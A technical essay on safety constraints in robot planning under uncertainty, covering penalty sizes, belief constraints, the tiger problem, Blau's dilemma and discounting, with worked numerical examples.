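A lottery or an explicit limit on risk solves the damaged-building problem, where every fixed penalty fails, but neither helps in Wang and colleagues' cup example. In that example, the limits apply to what the robot believes after it acts and reads its sensor, for every possible reading.

### Two hands and a cup

A kitchen robot in front of a storage area has to pick up a cup with its left or right hand. The left hand gets the cup with probability 0.9 and hits the storage area, which counts as an unsafe collision, with probability 0.1. The right hand gets the cup with probability 0.85, collides with probability 0.1, and leaves the robot back where it started with probability 0.05. After the attempt, a sensor shows either "cup" or "no cup", and both readings can be wrong.

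After either reading, the robot must assign a probability above 0.8 to holding the cup and a probability below 0.2 to having collided.

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives*, gives the sensor's probabilities. With the left hand, the sensor shows "no cup" with probability 0.7 after a collision and 0.2 when the hand holds the cup. With the right hand, it shows "no cup" with probability 0.2 whatever has happened, so the reading carries no information.

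Suppose the robot uses its left hand and the sensor shows "no cup". A collision followed by this reading has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and a successful pick-up followed by it has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Together they make 0.25. Dividing by this total gives a belief of 0.28 in a collision and 0.72 in holding the cup, and both numbers break the requirement. The same calculation for the other readings gives:

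| Hand | Reading | Probability of the reading | Belief in a collision | Belief in holding the cup | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | "cup" | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.96 | met |
| Left | "no cup" | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.72 | broken |
| Right | "cup" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | met |
| Right | "no cup" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 | met |

Only the right hand is acceptable. Looking again would not make the left hand acceptable, because the belief of 0.28 in a collision already violates the safety limit.

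Under the penalty encoding, using the left hand returns 0.9R − 0.1P and using the right hand returns 0.85R − 0.1P. The penalty terms are equal, so the left hand's return is higher by 0.05R for all positive P and R. If the robot could also refuse to act, for a return of zero, it would still never use the right hand, because it would use the left hand when P is below 9R and refuse when P is above 9R.

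In the graph of risk against reward, the right hand lies directly below the left hand because it has the same risk and a lower reward. This is worse than the ground-floor search in the building example, which lay below a line between two other plans. A lottery doesn't help either, since any plan that sometimes uses the left hand has a branch that breaks the requirement.

Explicit constraints on averages lead to the same choice. Wang and colleagues consider three kinds of model: those that limit expected cost, risk-sensitive ones and chance-constrained ones. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.2, both hands are allowed, since each has an expected cost of 0.1. The left hand is then chosen for its higher reward. Lowering the limit below 0.1 would rule out both hands. Also requiring an overall success probability above 0.8 would change nothing, because the left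 hand succeeds more often than the right. The example therefore shows that no P and R work, and it is also a counterexample to most of the constraints that people propose in place of penalties.

### Why a reward on states misses the difference

If the run ends after the reading, and r(s) is the reward for ending in state s, then the expected reward at a belief b is

Σₛ r(s) · b(s)

This is linear in the belief: halfway between two beliefs, the expected reward is halfway between their expected rewards.

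The possible beliefs after a reading, weighted by how likely each reading is, also average to the belief before it. For the left hand's belief in a collision, 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.10, the probability of a collision before the reading. This holds for every sensor, because readings divide the possible outcomes into groups without changing their overall proportions.

Write bₒ for the belief after reading o, and b̄ for the belief after acting but before the reading. The two facts combine into one line:

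Σₒ Pr(o) · Σₛ r(s) · bₒ(s) = Σₛ r(s) · b̄(s)

The right-hand side has no term for the sensor. For the left hand, b̄ is 0.1 for a collision and 0.9 for the cup, and these two numbers determine the expected reward no matter how far apart the possible beliefs are. But the requirement fails only because the possible beliefs are far apart. A belief of 0.1 for a collision and 0.9 for the cup would satisfy both conditions.

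The argument holds for any values a designer might assign to the three states, not just −P and R. The right hand beats the left only if 0.05 · r(ready) > 0.05 · r(goal), where "ready" is the state in which the robot has tried and is back where it started. The designer would therefore have to value an empty hand more than a hand holding the cup.

In a longer run, the robot can act on what it observes, so the spread of beliefs can raise its return but never lower it. The best return available from a belief is the maximum of several linear functions, one for each way of continuing. Such a maximum is convex, which means that its average over a set of beliefs is at least its value at their average. An ordinary POMDP planner therefore never gives up reward to avoid free information, but the cup requirement calls for the robot to do so.

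### The left hand with a worse sensor

Before acting, the left hand is as safe as the right and more likely to succeed. Its only fault is that its sensor works. Let q be the probability that the sensor shows "no cup" after a left-hand collision, and leave everything else as it is:

| q | Probability of "no cup" | Belief in a collision after "no cup" | Left hand acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
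| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.18 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.28 | no |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.36 | no |

The left hand collides in 10% of runs in every row. Using it is acceptable as long as q is below 0.45, meaning the sensor misses more than 55% of collisions. If reading the sensor were optional, the robot could satisfy the requirement with a success probability of 0.9 by using its left hand and not reading it.

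The right hand, conversely, is acceptable only because its sensor is useless. If its sensor also showed "no cup" after 70% of collisions, that reading would leave the robot with a belief of 0.28 in a collision and 0.68 in holding the cup, and neither hand would be acceptable. With a sensor that never errs, a collision leads to a belief of 1 in a collision, so any action that might cause a collision breaks the requirement, whether the limit is 0.2 or 0.99. As sensors improve, the every-branch requirement turns into the almost-sure one, and the designer's tolerance stops affecting which actions are acceptable.

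Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts with each hand and somebody inspects the storage area after every "no cup". On average, the inspector would find 7 of the left hand's 10 collisions in 25 inspections, and 2 of the right hand's 10 in 20 inspections. The requirement selects the right hand, which picks up fewer cups, collides just as often and leaves most of its collisions undiscovered.

### Blau's dilemma

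In the 1970s, operations researchers argued over the same difficulty in chance-constrained programming, a method for finding the best decision subject to conditions that must hold with a stated probability. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which information has negative value and perfect information is worth even less than information from a sample.

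Ordinary decision theory rules this out. In the notation of Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, with NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of action a when the unknown facts are θ, the expected value of perfect information is

E[ maxₐ NB(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ NB(a, θ) ]

The decision-maker chooses after learning θ in the left-hand term and before learning it in the right-hand term. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who learns θ can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

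A small invented example reproduces Blau's ordering. A depot stocks emergency generators at a cost of 1 each. It needs 10 in 95% of years and 100 in the other 5%, and it must meet demand with probability at least 0.9.

- Without a forecast, a stock of 10 is enough, at a cost of 10.
- With a perfect forecast, the depot has to stock 100 whenever it knows that a bad year is coming. The average cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, so the forecast is worth −4.5.
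- With a forecast that gives warning of 40% of bad years and never raises a false alarm, the depot stocks 100 in 2% of years. In the others the chance of high demand is about 3%, and a stock of 10 still complies. The average cost is 11.8, and the forecast is worth −1.8.

The value is negative because the every-branch requirement applies the limit again after each forecast, so the depot is not allowed to ignore what it hears. A chance constraint would apply the 0.9 only once, before the forecast. The plan "stock 10 whatever the forecast" would then still be allowed, and no forecast could do harm. One of Iskandar's results fits this explanation. Perfect information never has negative value even under a very cautious rule that ranks plans by their worst expected benefit over a whole set of probability distributions, because plans are ranked as a whole, in advance. Caution alone is therefore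 not enough to make information harmful, although Iskandar cites work by Wakker showing that some preferences outside expected utility do make people averse to it.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separated the two parts of the dilemma. Both values are negative, and the value of perfect information is lower. They complained that Blau then moved on to philosophical objections about Bayesian and classical statistics, and only hinted at how chance-constrained programming relates to them. Their complaint is fair about the wider lesson, but it does not affect a case like the depot.

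A decade later Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by introducing a utility function, which turned the chance-constrained problem into one of maximizing expected utility. The anomaly disappeared in the new problem. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, answered that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one, so this result did not refute Blau. The same point applies when a designer replaces a constraint with a penalty and an awkward result disappears. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed this exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

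Others blamed the constraint. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* calls the technique "seriously deficient" for modelling and compares it unfavourably with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the corrective steps available after a bad outcome and their costs. Suppose a shortage at the depot costs 1,000. A stock of 10 then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60. A perfect forecast lowers this to 14.5, so the forecast is worth 45.5. The depot acts as it did under the chance constraint, both with and without the forecast. The forecast's value changes from negative to positive because the calculation now includes the harm of running short.

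The forecast makes the depot spend more, but it also eliminates the shortages. The robot picking up the cup, by contrast, makes five fewer successful pick-ups in every hundred and has just as many collisions.

### The case for judging every branch

Wang and colleagues defend their requirement by citing driverless cars and disaster rescue, especially cases where a violation does irreversible damage to the robot. When damage is permanent, limiting the risk on every branch also limits the overall risk. But irreversibility is a reason to want fewer collisions, and in the cup example the robot causes the same number with either hand. To defend the requirement, they need an example in which the robot still has a choice to make after it reaches the bad belief.

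Such cases are common. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that a limit on an average over future observations allows large deviations in individual cases, so it ensures safety only in limited circumstances. For example, the rover can stay within its average budget while driving into tunnel A after a "rocky" reading. The every-branch requirement prevents damage here because the rover can still turn to tunnel B. It also lets the rover benefit from information, since two "clear" readings allow it to enter a tunnel that would otherwise be off limits. In the cup example, the reading arrives once the damage has already been done or avoided, so the robot can't use it to change the outcome.

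A requirement could account for this difference by applying to what the robot knows when it chooses. Zhitnikov and Indelman constrain the belief twice after an action, once before the observation and once after it. They believe they are the first to constrain it before the observation. If only that earlier condition applied, the left hand would satisfy it, with a believed collision probability of 0.1, and the rover would still have to stay out of tunnel A after a "rocky" reading.

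*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) sets a related requirement. From every belief except those at the end of the run, the probability of staying safe until the end must reach a given level. If that level is 0.8 in the cup example and the run ends with the sensor reading, the left hand passes, because the requirement applies only to the initial belief, where the probability is 0.9. If the robot then stands still for one more step, the requirement also applies to the belief after "no cup", and the left hand fails because the probability there is 0.72. Since an idle step can change the result, whoever writes such a requirement should choose the end of the run deliberately.

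Wang also weakens the every-branch requirement to save computation, by introducing partial policies that prepare for only a sample of the possible observations. The robot has to plan again if it meets one of the others, and Wang proves that the probability that a partial policy fails is at most the probability of replanning. A plan that uses the left hand and prepares only for the reading "cup" has a replanning probability of 0.25, so it would be accepted if the user tolerates 0.25 but not if the user tolerates only 0.2. This tolerance limits how often a bad branch may occur, which the original requirement ignores.

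### Charging for the hand, or for the belief

Suppose the designer wants the every-branch requirement, for example because a regulator demands it. Since a reward may depend on the action, the designer can penalize the robot for using its left hand. Any action penalty above 0.05R makes the right hand optimal. With R = P = 100, the left hand returns 80 and the right hand returns 75, so an action penalty of 6 makes the right hand better.

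This works only because the designer has already computed the beliefs, found that using the left hand violates the requirement, and added a penalty for it to the reward. If the sensor deteriorates to q = 0.4, the left hand becomes acceptable, but the penalty remains and the robot keeps using the right hand. In a longer task, the designer would have to solve the planning problem itself to work out which actions to penalize after which histories.

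A penalty above R = 100 for the reading "no cup" also selects the right hand here, because the left hand produces that reading in 25% of runs and the right hand in 20%. With a penalty of 120, the return is 50 for the left hand and 51 for the right. But this also penalizes the robot for the right hand's reading, which is uninformative. And at q = 0.5, the requirement still forbids the left hand, while the same penalty gives the left hand the higher return, 52.4 to 51.

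The other repair is to charge for the belief. In 2010 Araya-López and colleagues introduced ρ-POMDPs, in which the reward ρ is a function of the belief. As *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains, an ordinary POMDP is the special case in which ρ is linear in the belief, and a ρ-POMDP allows any function at all. The designer can therefore subtract a fixed amount K whenever the belief after the reading breaks the requirement. The left hand pays K in a quarter of runs and the right hand never does:

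- left hand: 0.9R − 0.1P − 0.25K
- right hand: 0.85R − 0.1P

The right hand is optimal if 0.25K > 0.05R, which means K > 0.2R. With R = P = 100, K has to exceed 20. At K = 10 the left hand is still better, with a value of 77.5 compared with 75 for the right. At K = 30 the left hand's value drops to 72.5, so the right hand is better.

Unlike the penalty P, K has no upper limit, because the acceptable policy never incurs it. Whether K applies also depends on the sensor. At q = 0.4, the left hand no longer leads to a forbidden belief, so K doesn't apply and the robot uses the left hand, as the requirement allows. But the minimum K depends on how likely the forbidden branch is, because K times the probability of reaching a forbidden belief must exceed the extra reward from breaking the requirement, here 0.05R. If the bad reading came up once in a thousand runs and the extra reward stayed the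 same, K would have to exceed 50R.

The difficulty with this repair lies in the solvers. According to *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020), offline planning for ρ-POMDPs needs a reward that is piecewise linear and convex, or an approximation of that form. This suits active perception, where the robot earns reward for being certain. It cannot work for the cup. To prefer a left hand with a useless sensor to one with a working sensor, as the requirement does, the reward has to satisfy

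0.25 · ρ(0.28) + 0.75 · ρ(0.04) < ρ(0.10)

where the numbers in brackets are beliefs in a collision. Convexity means that the left side is never smaller than the right. So no convex reward can express the requirement, however closely it approximates something else.

The 2026 paper on Lipschitz-continuous rewards mentions uses for rewards of other shapes, such as covert and privacy-preserving control, in which the agent should keep uncertainty high. The paper deals with rewards that change at a limited rate as the belief changes, which excludes a penalty that jumps from 0 to K at a belief of 0.2. A designer could replace the jump with a ramp that starts at 0.2 and reaches K at 0.28, and the result of the cup example would be the same. But a policy whose worst belief was 0.21 would receive a penalty of only K/8, and the closer a violation is to 0.2, the larger K would have to be to deter it.

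*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) avoids these restrictions by using tree search, which can evaluate any ρ at the beliefs it reaches. One of its test problems rewards the agent when its belief in some location exceeds a threshold, so the reward jumps as the charge K does. Such a planner could handle the cup, but because it samples readings, it may miss rare branches, which are the ones that need the largest K.

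Wang's thesis keeps the requirement separate from the reward. Its last algorithm discards policies that fail safe reachability in even one branch, then improves the reward among the rest, with a proven bound on how far the result can fall short of the best valid policy. In the cup example, the algorithm chooses the right hand without a penalty K. The designer has to supply the limits of 0.8 and 0.2 with either method, because the penalty also needs them to define which beliefs are forbidden.

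## How large a penalty must be when no risk is allowed

If the designer permits no risk and some policy carries none, the penalty P on unsafe states has no upper limit, just like the penalty K on forbidden beliefs. Raising P then lowers the return of every unsafe policy and leaves the return of safe ones unchanged. In the damaged building, where the risk limit was 0.1, P could be too large because the acceptable plan carried some risk, so the penalty lowered its return too.

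### A simple bound

Suppose a planner chooses among finitely many deterministic policies, an unsafe state ends the run, and there is no discounting. Write V(π) for a policy's expected reward without the penalty and ρ(π) for its risk. Its return is then V(π) − Pρ(π). Let V_safe be the highest expected reward of any policy with zero risk. An unsafe policy π has a lower return than the best safe one if

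P > (V(π) − V_safe) / ρ(π)

This has to hold for every unsafe policy. To get a single number, take the best reward of any unsafe policy, V_unsafe, and the smallest positive risk, ρ_min. Any positive penalty is enough if

P > (V_unsafe − V_safe) / ρ_min

The proof starts from the bound V(π) − Pρ(π) ≤ V_unsafe − Pρ_min < V_safe, which holds for every unsafe policy π. A lottery's return is the average of the returns of the policies in it, so a lottery that includes an unsafe policy also returns less than V_safe. Every optimal policy is therefore safe and has the highest return of any safe policy.

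In the damaged building, the only plan without risk is to wait outside, which earns a reward of 0. The bound on the penalty is (15 − 0)/0.1 = 150, although any penalty above 50 is enough. The bound is higher than necessary because it combines the reward of searching every floor (15) with the risk of searching only the ground floor (0.1), and no plan has both.

Computing the bound requires V_safe, V_unsafe and the smallest positive risk, ρ_min. V_safe is the value of the constrained problem, which the designer hoped to avoid solving. The designer can instead use the reward of any known safe policy, which makes P larger, and can replace V_unsafe with an upper limit on the total reward. ρ_min is harder to find. If every possible transition and observation has a probability of at least 0.1 and the initial state is known, an accident that can happen within ten steps has a probability of at least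 10⁻²⁰. With this value for ρ_min, P would have to be more than 10²⁰ times the difference in reward. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes finding a feasibly computable lower bound for the penalty as a significant challenge.

The bound also depends on the penalty being proportional to risk. Suppose the designer instead subtracts P times the square of the risk, and the robot may randomise between waiting outside and searching every floor. Each unit of risk brings 50 units of reward, so the robot chooses the risk ρ that maximises 50ρ − Pρ². For any P above about 83, the best choice is 25/P, which shrinks as P grows but never reaches zero. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as squares typically have to grow indefinitely to match a constraint exactly. A finite penalty can match it only if the penalty has a kink at the constraint's limit and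 further conditions hold.

### Two doors and a tiger

If the state is visible and there are finitely many states and actions, a planner usually needs to compare only finitely many policies, so ρ_min is positive. But a POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs and policies, and the policies' risks can come arbitrarily close to zero.

A one-shot version of the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, shows this. An agent faces two doors. Behind one is a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which brings a penalty of P. The tiger is initially equally likely to be behind either door. The agent may listen as often as it likes but loses 1 each time. Each sound points to the tiger's door with probability 0.85, independently of the others. The agent can then open a door or walk away for a payoff of 0.

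Two sounds from opposite doors cancel out, so only the lead matters, meaning how many more sounds have come from one door than from the other. Each additional sound in the lead multiplies the odds that the tiger is behind that door by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. If the agent opens the other door at a lead of k, it meets the tiger with probability

ε_k = 1 / (1 + 5.67ᵏ)

Reaching this lead takes k(1 − 2ε_k)/0.7 sounds on average. Each sound moves the lead towards the tiger's true door by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, and the final lead in that direction is k with probability 1 − ε_k and −k with probability ε_k, so its average is k(1 − 2ε_k).

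For a lead of three, the risk is 0.0055 and the agent listens 4.24 times on average. At P = 100 its return is 9.95 − 0.55 − 4.24 = 5.16, which is better than stopping at a lead of two (3.99) or four (4.19). The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| Penalty P | Best policy | Risk | Average number of sounds | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | open at a lead of 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.16 |
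| 1,000 | open at a lead of 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 3.32 |
| 10,000 | open at a lead of 5 | 0.017% | 7.1 | 1.15 |
| 40,000 | open at a lead of 6 | 0.003% | 8.6 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No sound rules out either door, so walking away is the only policy with zero risk. The agent walks away only when the penalty P exceeds about 47,300, nearly 5,000 times the reward. Raising P from 100 to 1,000, or from 1,000 to 10,000, only makes the agent wait for one more sound before opening a door.

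The simple bound gives no finite penalty here because ρ_min is zero. A finite penalty still works because the agent loses reward by reducing the risk. To reach a lead of seven, it has to listen ten times on average, which uses up the whole reward.

If listening is free, no finite P produces zero risk. The return from opening at a lead of k is 10 − (10 + P)ε_k, which is positive for any P once k is large enough, so the agent never prefers to walk away. It also has no optimal policy, since waiting for one more sound always improves the return. With a discount factor below 1, an optimal policy exists because later rewards count for less. The agent still opens a door with positive probability, because some policy that opens a door has a positive return and walking away returns 0.

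Limiting the number of free sounds makes the required penalty finite again. If the agent can listen at most n times, its strongest possible evidence is n sounds from the same door. It then opens the other door unless P exceeds 10 × 5.67ⁿ, which is about 58,000 for five sounds and 341 million for ten. For ten sounds, the simple bound is about 3.4 billion, ten times the penalty needed.

Improving the sensor also raises the required penalty, unless the new sensor is perfect. When listening reduces the agent's reward and the sensor is right 95% of the time, the agent walks away only if P exceeds about 19 billion. An agent that walked away with the old sensor and a P of 50,000 would therefore start opening doors after an upgrade to the 95% sensor. If the sensor is always right, one sound identifies the safe door, and any positive penalty gives a policy with zero risk.

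The almost-sure requirement depends only on what is possible, so it gives the same answer for the tiger problem with an 85% sensor as with a 95% sensor, but the required penalty differs between the two by a factor of about 400,000. Checking whether any policy meets the requirement can still take a lot of computation because, as Junges and colleagues point out, the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states.

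### Theorems for visible states

Several theorems guarantee that a finite penalty is enough when the agent can see the state. Each needs an assumption that prevents the smallest positive risk, or an analogous quantity, from being arbitrarily close to zero.

*Safe Value Functions* assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and discounting. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A car that is still on the road but going too fast to stop before a wall is outside the kernel. Because the dynamics are deterministic, leaving the kernel makes failure certain, so there are no small risks for the penalty to deter.

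The theorem also assumes that, outside the kernel, failure happens within some maximum time T_f. Without such a limit, the system could postpone failure until discounting made the penalty negligible. For continuous time, any penalty above the following threshold is sufficient:

P* = (R_out · τ − V_min) · exp(T_f/τ) − R_out · τ

Here R_out is the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel, V_min is the lowest return of an optimal safe policy from any state inside it, and τ is the time over which discounting reduces a reward to about 37% of its value. With any penalty above P*, however large, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and optimal among safe policies. The paper shows that this does not generally hold when the designer permits some risk.

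In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it earns 1 per unit of time while falling. From the edge, the robot needs 5 units of time to reach the far end. With τ = 1, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts 5.

The required penalty also depends on how the designer describes the task. In a simulation of a satellite that has to stay in orbit, the paper keeps the dynamics and the discount factor the same and changes only the reward:

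- If the satellite earns 1 only at the target equilibrium, any positive penalty is enough.
- If it earns 1 whenever its position is near the target, whatever its velocity, the penalty has to be about 111. A satellite that is already moving too fast to recover can collect this reward too.
- If it instead loses reward for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136, since some safe states now have low values.

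Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula with fewer unknowns. They also assume deterministic dynamics, and that a system which can no longer avoid failure fails within H steps. After a failure it receives −C at every step forever. With rewards per step between r_min and r_max, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure follows within H = 10 steps, and 151 if H = 500. The designer needs to know the reward range and H, but not which states are the ones from which failure is unavoidable.

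The paper's appendix sketches an extension to random outcomes. It calls an action safe if its risk is below p, and assumes that any other action leads to an accident within H steps with probability at least q. The algebra requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, which is impossible because the definitions imply that q is at most p. The argument can be repaired if the safe action has no risk. C must then exceed (r_max − r_min)/(qγᴴ) − r_max, which is about 110 for the 10-step case if q is 0.01. In the tiger problem, q would be zero because the agent can make the risk of opening a door as small as it likes by listening first.

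Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow random outcomes from the start and define safety differently. For them, a safe policy is one with the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, even if that probability is not zero. Their model has a visible state and no discounting, and an unsafe state ends the run. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

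min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish a run from any starting state. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. It is unrelated to the C used by Thomas and colleagues.

Like the simple bound, the formula divides a difference in reward, which is at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)D, by a difference in risk, which is at least C. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a diameter of 50 steps and a controllability of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 1.1 × 50/0.1 = 550. With a controllability of 0.01, it must exceed 5,500.

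The paper defines C as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, which is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. To be useful, C has to mean the smallest nonzero difference. According to the theorem, any penalty smaller than the formula's also makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. That cannot be right when the safest route is also the most rewarding, since no penalty is necessary then. In the paper's experiment with a four-state chain, a smaller penalty sometimes still produced safe policies. The formula is therefore better read as giving a sufficient penalty than the smallest one.

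Calculating C and D would require knowing how often and how quickly every policy ends a run, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty while it learns. The estimate is the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has encountered. This amounts to setting C to 1, which is correct for a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal. In other environments, they expect the estimate to grow as accidents lower the agent's value estimates. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, an agent with this penalty collided far less often than agents trained with an explicit cost limit of zero, but it also earned less reward. The result supports the method in practice, though the theorem does not cover it.

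### When the policy has to stay random

Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, measured by the entropy of its choice of action, so that it keeps trying alternatives. A weight called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the result of *Safe Value Functions* to such algorithms, again for deterministic dynamics. With the bonus, no finite penalty is enough to rule out failure completely, because the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, including those that lead to certain failure.

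For any δ above zero, every penalty above some finite threshold keeps the probability of each fatal action at or below δ in states from which the system could still stay safe. A large enough penalty also brings the probabilities of all other actions as close as desired to those of the best strictly safe policy.

Take a single choice in which a safe action is worth 0 and a fatal one 1 − P. At temperature α, the agent picks the fatal action with probability

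1 / (1 + exp((P − 1)/α))

To keep the probability of picking the fatal action below 0.001, P must exceed about 7.9 at a temperature of 1 and about 70 at a temperature of 10. A penalty that works at one temperature can therefore fail at a higher one. The limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent that faces this choice 1,000 times, with a probability of 0.001 each time, has a 63% chance of picking the fatal action at least once.

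Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty above some finite threshold makes the agent safe if it stops acting randomly after training and always takes the most probable action. In the single-choice example, the threshold is 1 at every temperature, because the fatal action is less probable than the safe one when P exceeds 1. In longer problems, the threshold can rise with the temperature, as it did in their grid world with a cliff.

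Keeping the bonus during training draws the agent towards states where many actions are still safe, and so away from the edge of the safe region. In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. The safety guarantee covers only the undisturbed system, and the evidence for this robustness is experimental.

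### What a very large penalty costs

A designer who does not know the threshold could in theory pick a very large P, because an exact solver would return the same policy for every value above the threshold. But approximate solvers and learning agents can do worse as P grows.

In the tiger problem at P = 10,000, opening at a lead of five returns only 0.02 more than opening at a lead of six. Possible outcomes range from below −10,000 to about 10, so a solver accurate to 0.01% of this range can be wrong by about 1, almost the entire return of the best policy.

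Rare accidents also make returns hard to estimate by simulation. At a lead of five, the agent meets the tiger about once in 5,800 runs. If a planner simulates 1,000 runs, there is an 84% chance that none of them includes the tiger, and the planner then estimates the return at about 2.9 instead of 1.15. A single encounter lowers the estimate by 10, far below the true value. Getting the standard error down to 0.01, half the difference between a lead of five and a lead of six, would take about 170 million runs. Raising P increases the number of runs needed, because the rare accident then contributes more to the variance.

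The same variance affects agents that learn by trial and error. *CSPO* notes that large penalty coefficients can make policy updates noisier and behaviour overly conservative. In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a larger C substantially reduced accidents during training, but the agent took longer to earn high rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Large penalties lengthened training, and small ones produced unsafe policies.

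*Safe Value Functions* therefore recommends the smallest sufficient penalty, even though its theorem allows any larger one, so the threshold must still be found. The paper also leaves open whether any finite penalty ensures safety when a neural network represents the values. Lowering the network's estimate for a dangerous state also changes its estimates for similar safe states, whereas the proof relies on keeping these estimates separate.

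Other methods avoid subtracting a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) caps the value of a task at a separately learned safety value, so a high reward cannot make up for a lack of safety. The designer still has to scale the safety values to match the size of the task's returns.

### Refusing the task

An agent facing a very large penalty may refuse the task. In the tiger problem at P = 50,000, it gives up a reward of 10 that it could get with a risk of about 1 in 33,000. Many designers would call this overcautious.

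If the designer requires zero risk, walking away is the correct policy. An explicit zero-risk constraint would produce the same policy, because no amount of listening can make the agent certain which door is safe. The refusal therefore results from the requirement, not from the use of a penalty. A designer who objects to the refusal is willing to accept some risk and should state how much, but the difficulties of using a fixed penalty with a nonzero risk limit then apply.

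The reply does not apply to every refusal to act. When Massiani and colleagues trained their hopping robot at high temperatures with a penalty of 500, some policies hopped forward as intended, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Both kinds coped well with disturbances. Since the robot could hop safely, it did not have to stand still to meet the safety requirement. The entropy bonus and the reward for staying upright made inaction attractive, and a designer could fix this without accepting more risk.

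Refusing to act also fails when inaction can cause the harm. Suppose a medical robot can treat a patient, with a 2% risk of death, or do nothing, with a 20% risk. If the patient's death is the unsafe state, no policy can satisfy an explicit constraint of zero risk. A large finite penalty makes the robot treat the patient, because treatment has the lower risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define safety in this way, as favouring the lower risk.

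An infinite penalty would lose this advantage. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under a worst-case constraint, lets the penalty grow without bound and proves that the optimal policy under the resulting infinite penalty almost surely satisfies the constraint, provided its value is finite. If no policy can comply, every policy has a value of minus infinity. The medical robot would then have no reason to prefer a 2% risk of death to a 20% risk.

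## Goal rewards, discounting and reward shaping

Without the goal reward R, a planner with only the penalty P would always keep the robot waiting outside the damaged building, because every other plan carries some risk. Only the ratio P/R matters, so raising R to make the robot act more readily also weakens the penalty. With a discount factor γ below 1, the goal reward is worth more the sooner the robot reaches the goal, so the robot may accept a risk of crashing to arrive sooner.

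### A short route and a safe one

Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 by two routes. The short route takes five steps and has a 10% chance of a crash on the last one. The safe route takes twenty steps and has no risk. Reaching the goal or crashing ends the run. A reward that arrives after k steps counts for γᵏ of its value, so the returns are:

- short route: γ⁵ · (0.9 − 0.1P)
- safe route: γ²⁰

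Dividing both by γ⁵ shows that the safe route is better if γ¹⁵ > 0.9 − 0.1P, which means P > 9 − 10γ¹⁵.

| Discount factor γ | Short route, before the penalty | Safe route | Penalty needed for the safe route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 | above 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.36 | above 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.82 | above 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | any |

The routes and the 10% risk are the same in every row, and only the value of arriving fifteen steps sooner changes. Without discounting, the safe route would have the higher expected return even with no penalty, because it always reaches the goal.

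Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping the sum of rewards finite over an endless run. The required penalty also depends on the length of a time step. If an engineer doubles the rate at which the robot makes decisions, the routes take ten and forty steps, and at γ = 0.95 the penalty has to exceed 6.9 instead of 4.4. A robot with a penalty of 5 would then switch from the safe route to the short one, unless the engineer also changed γ.

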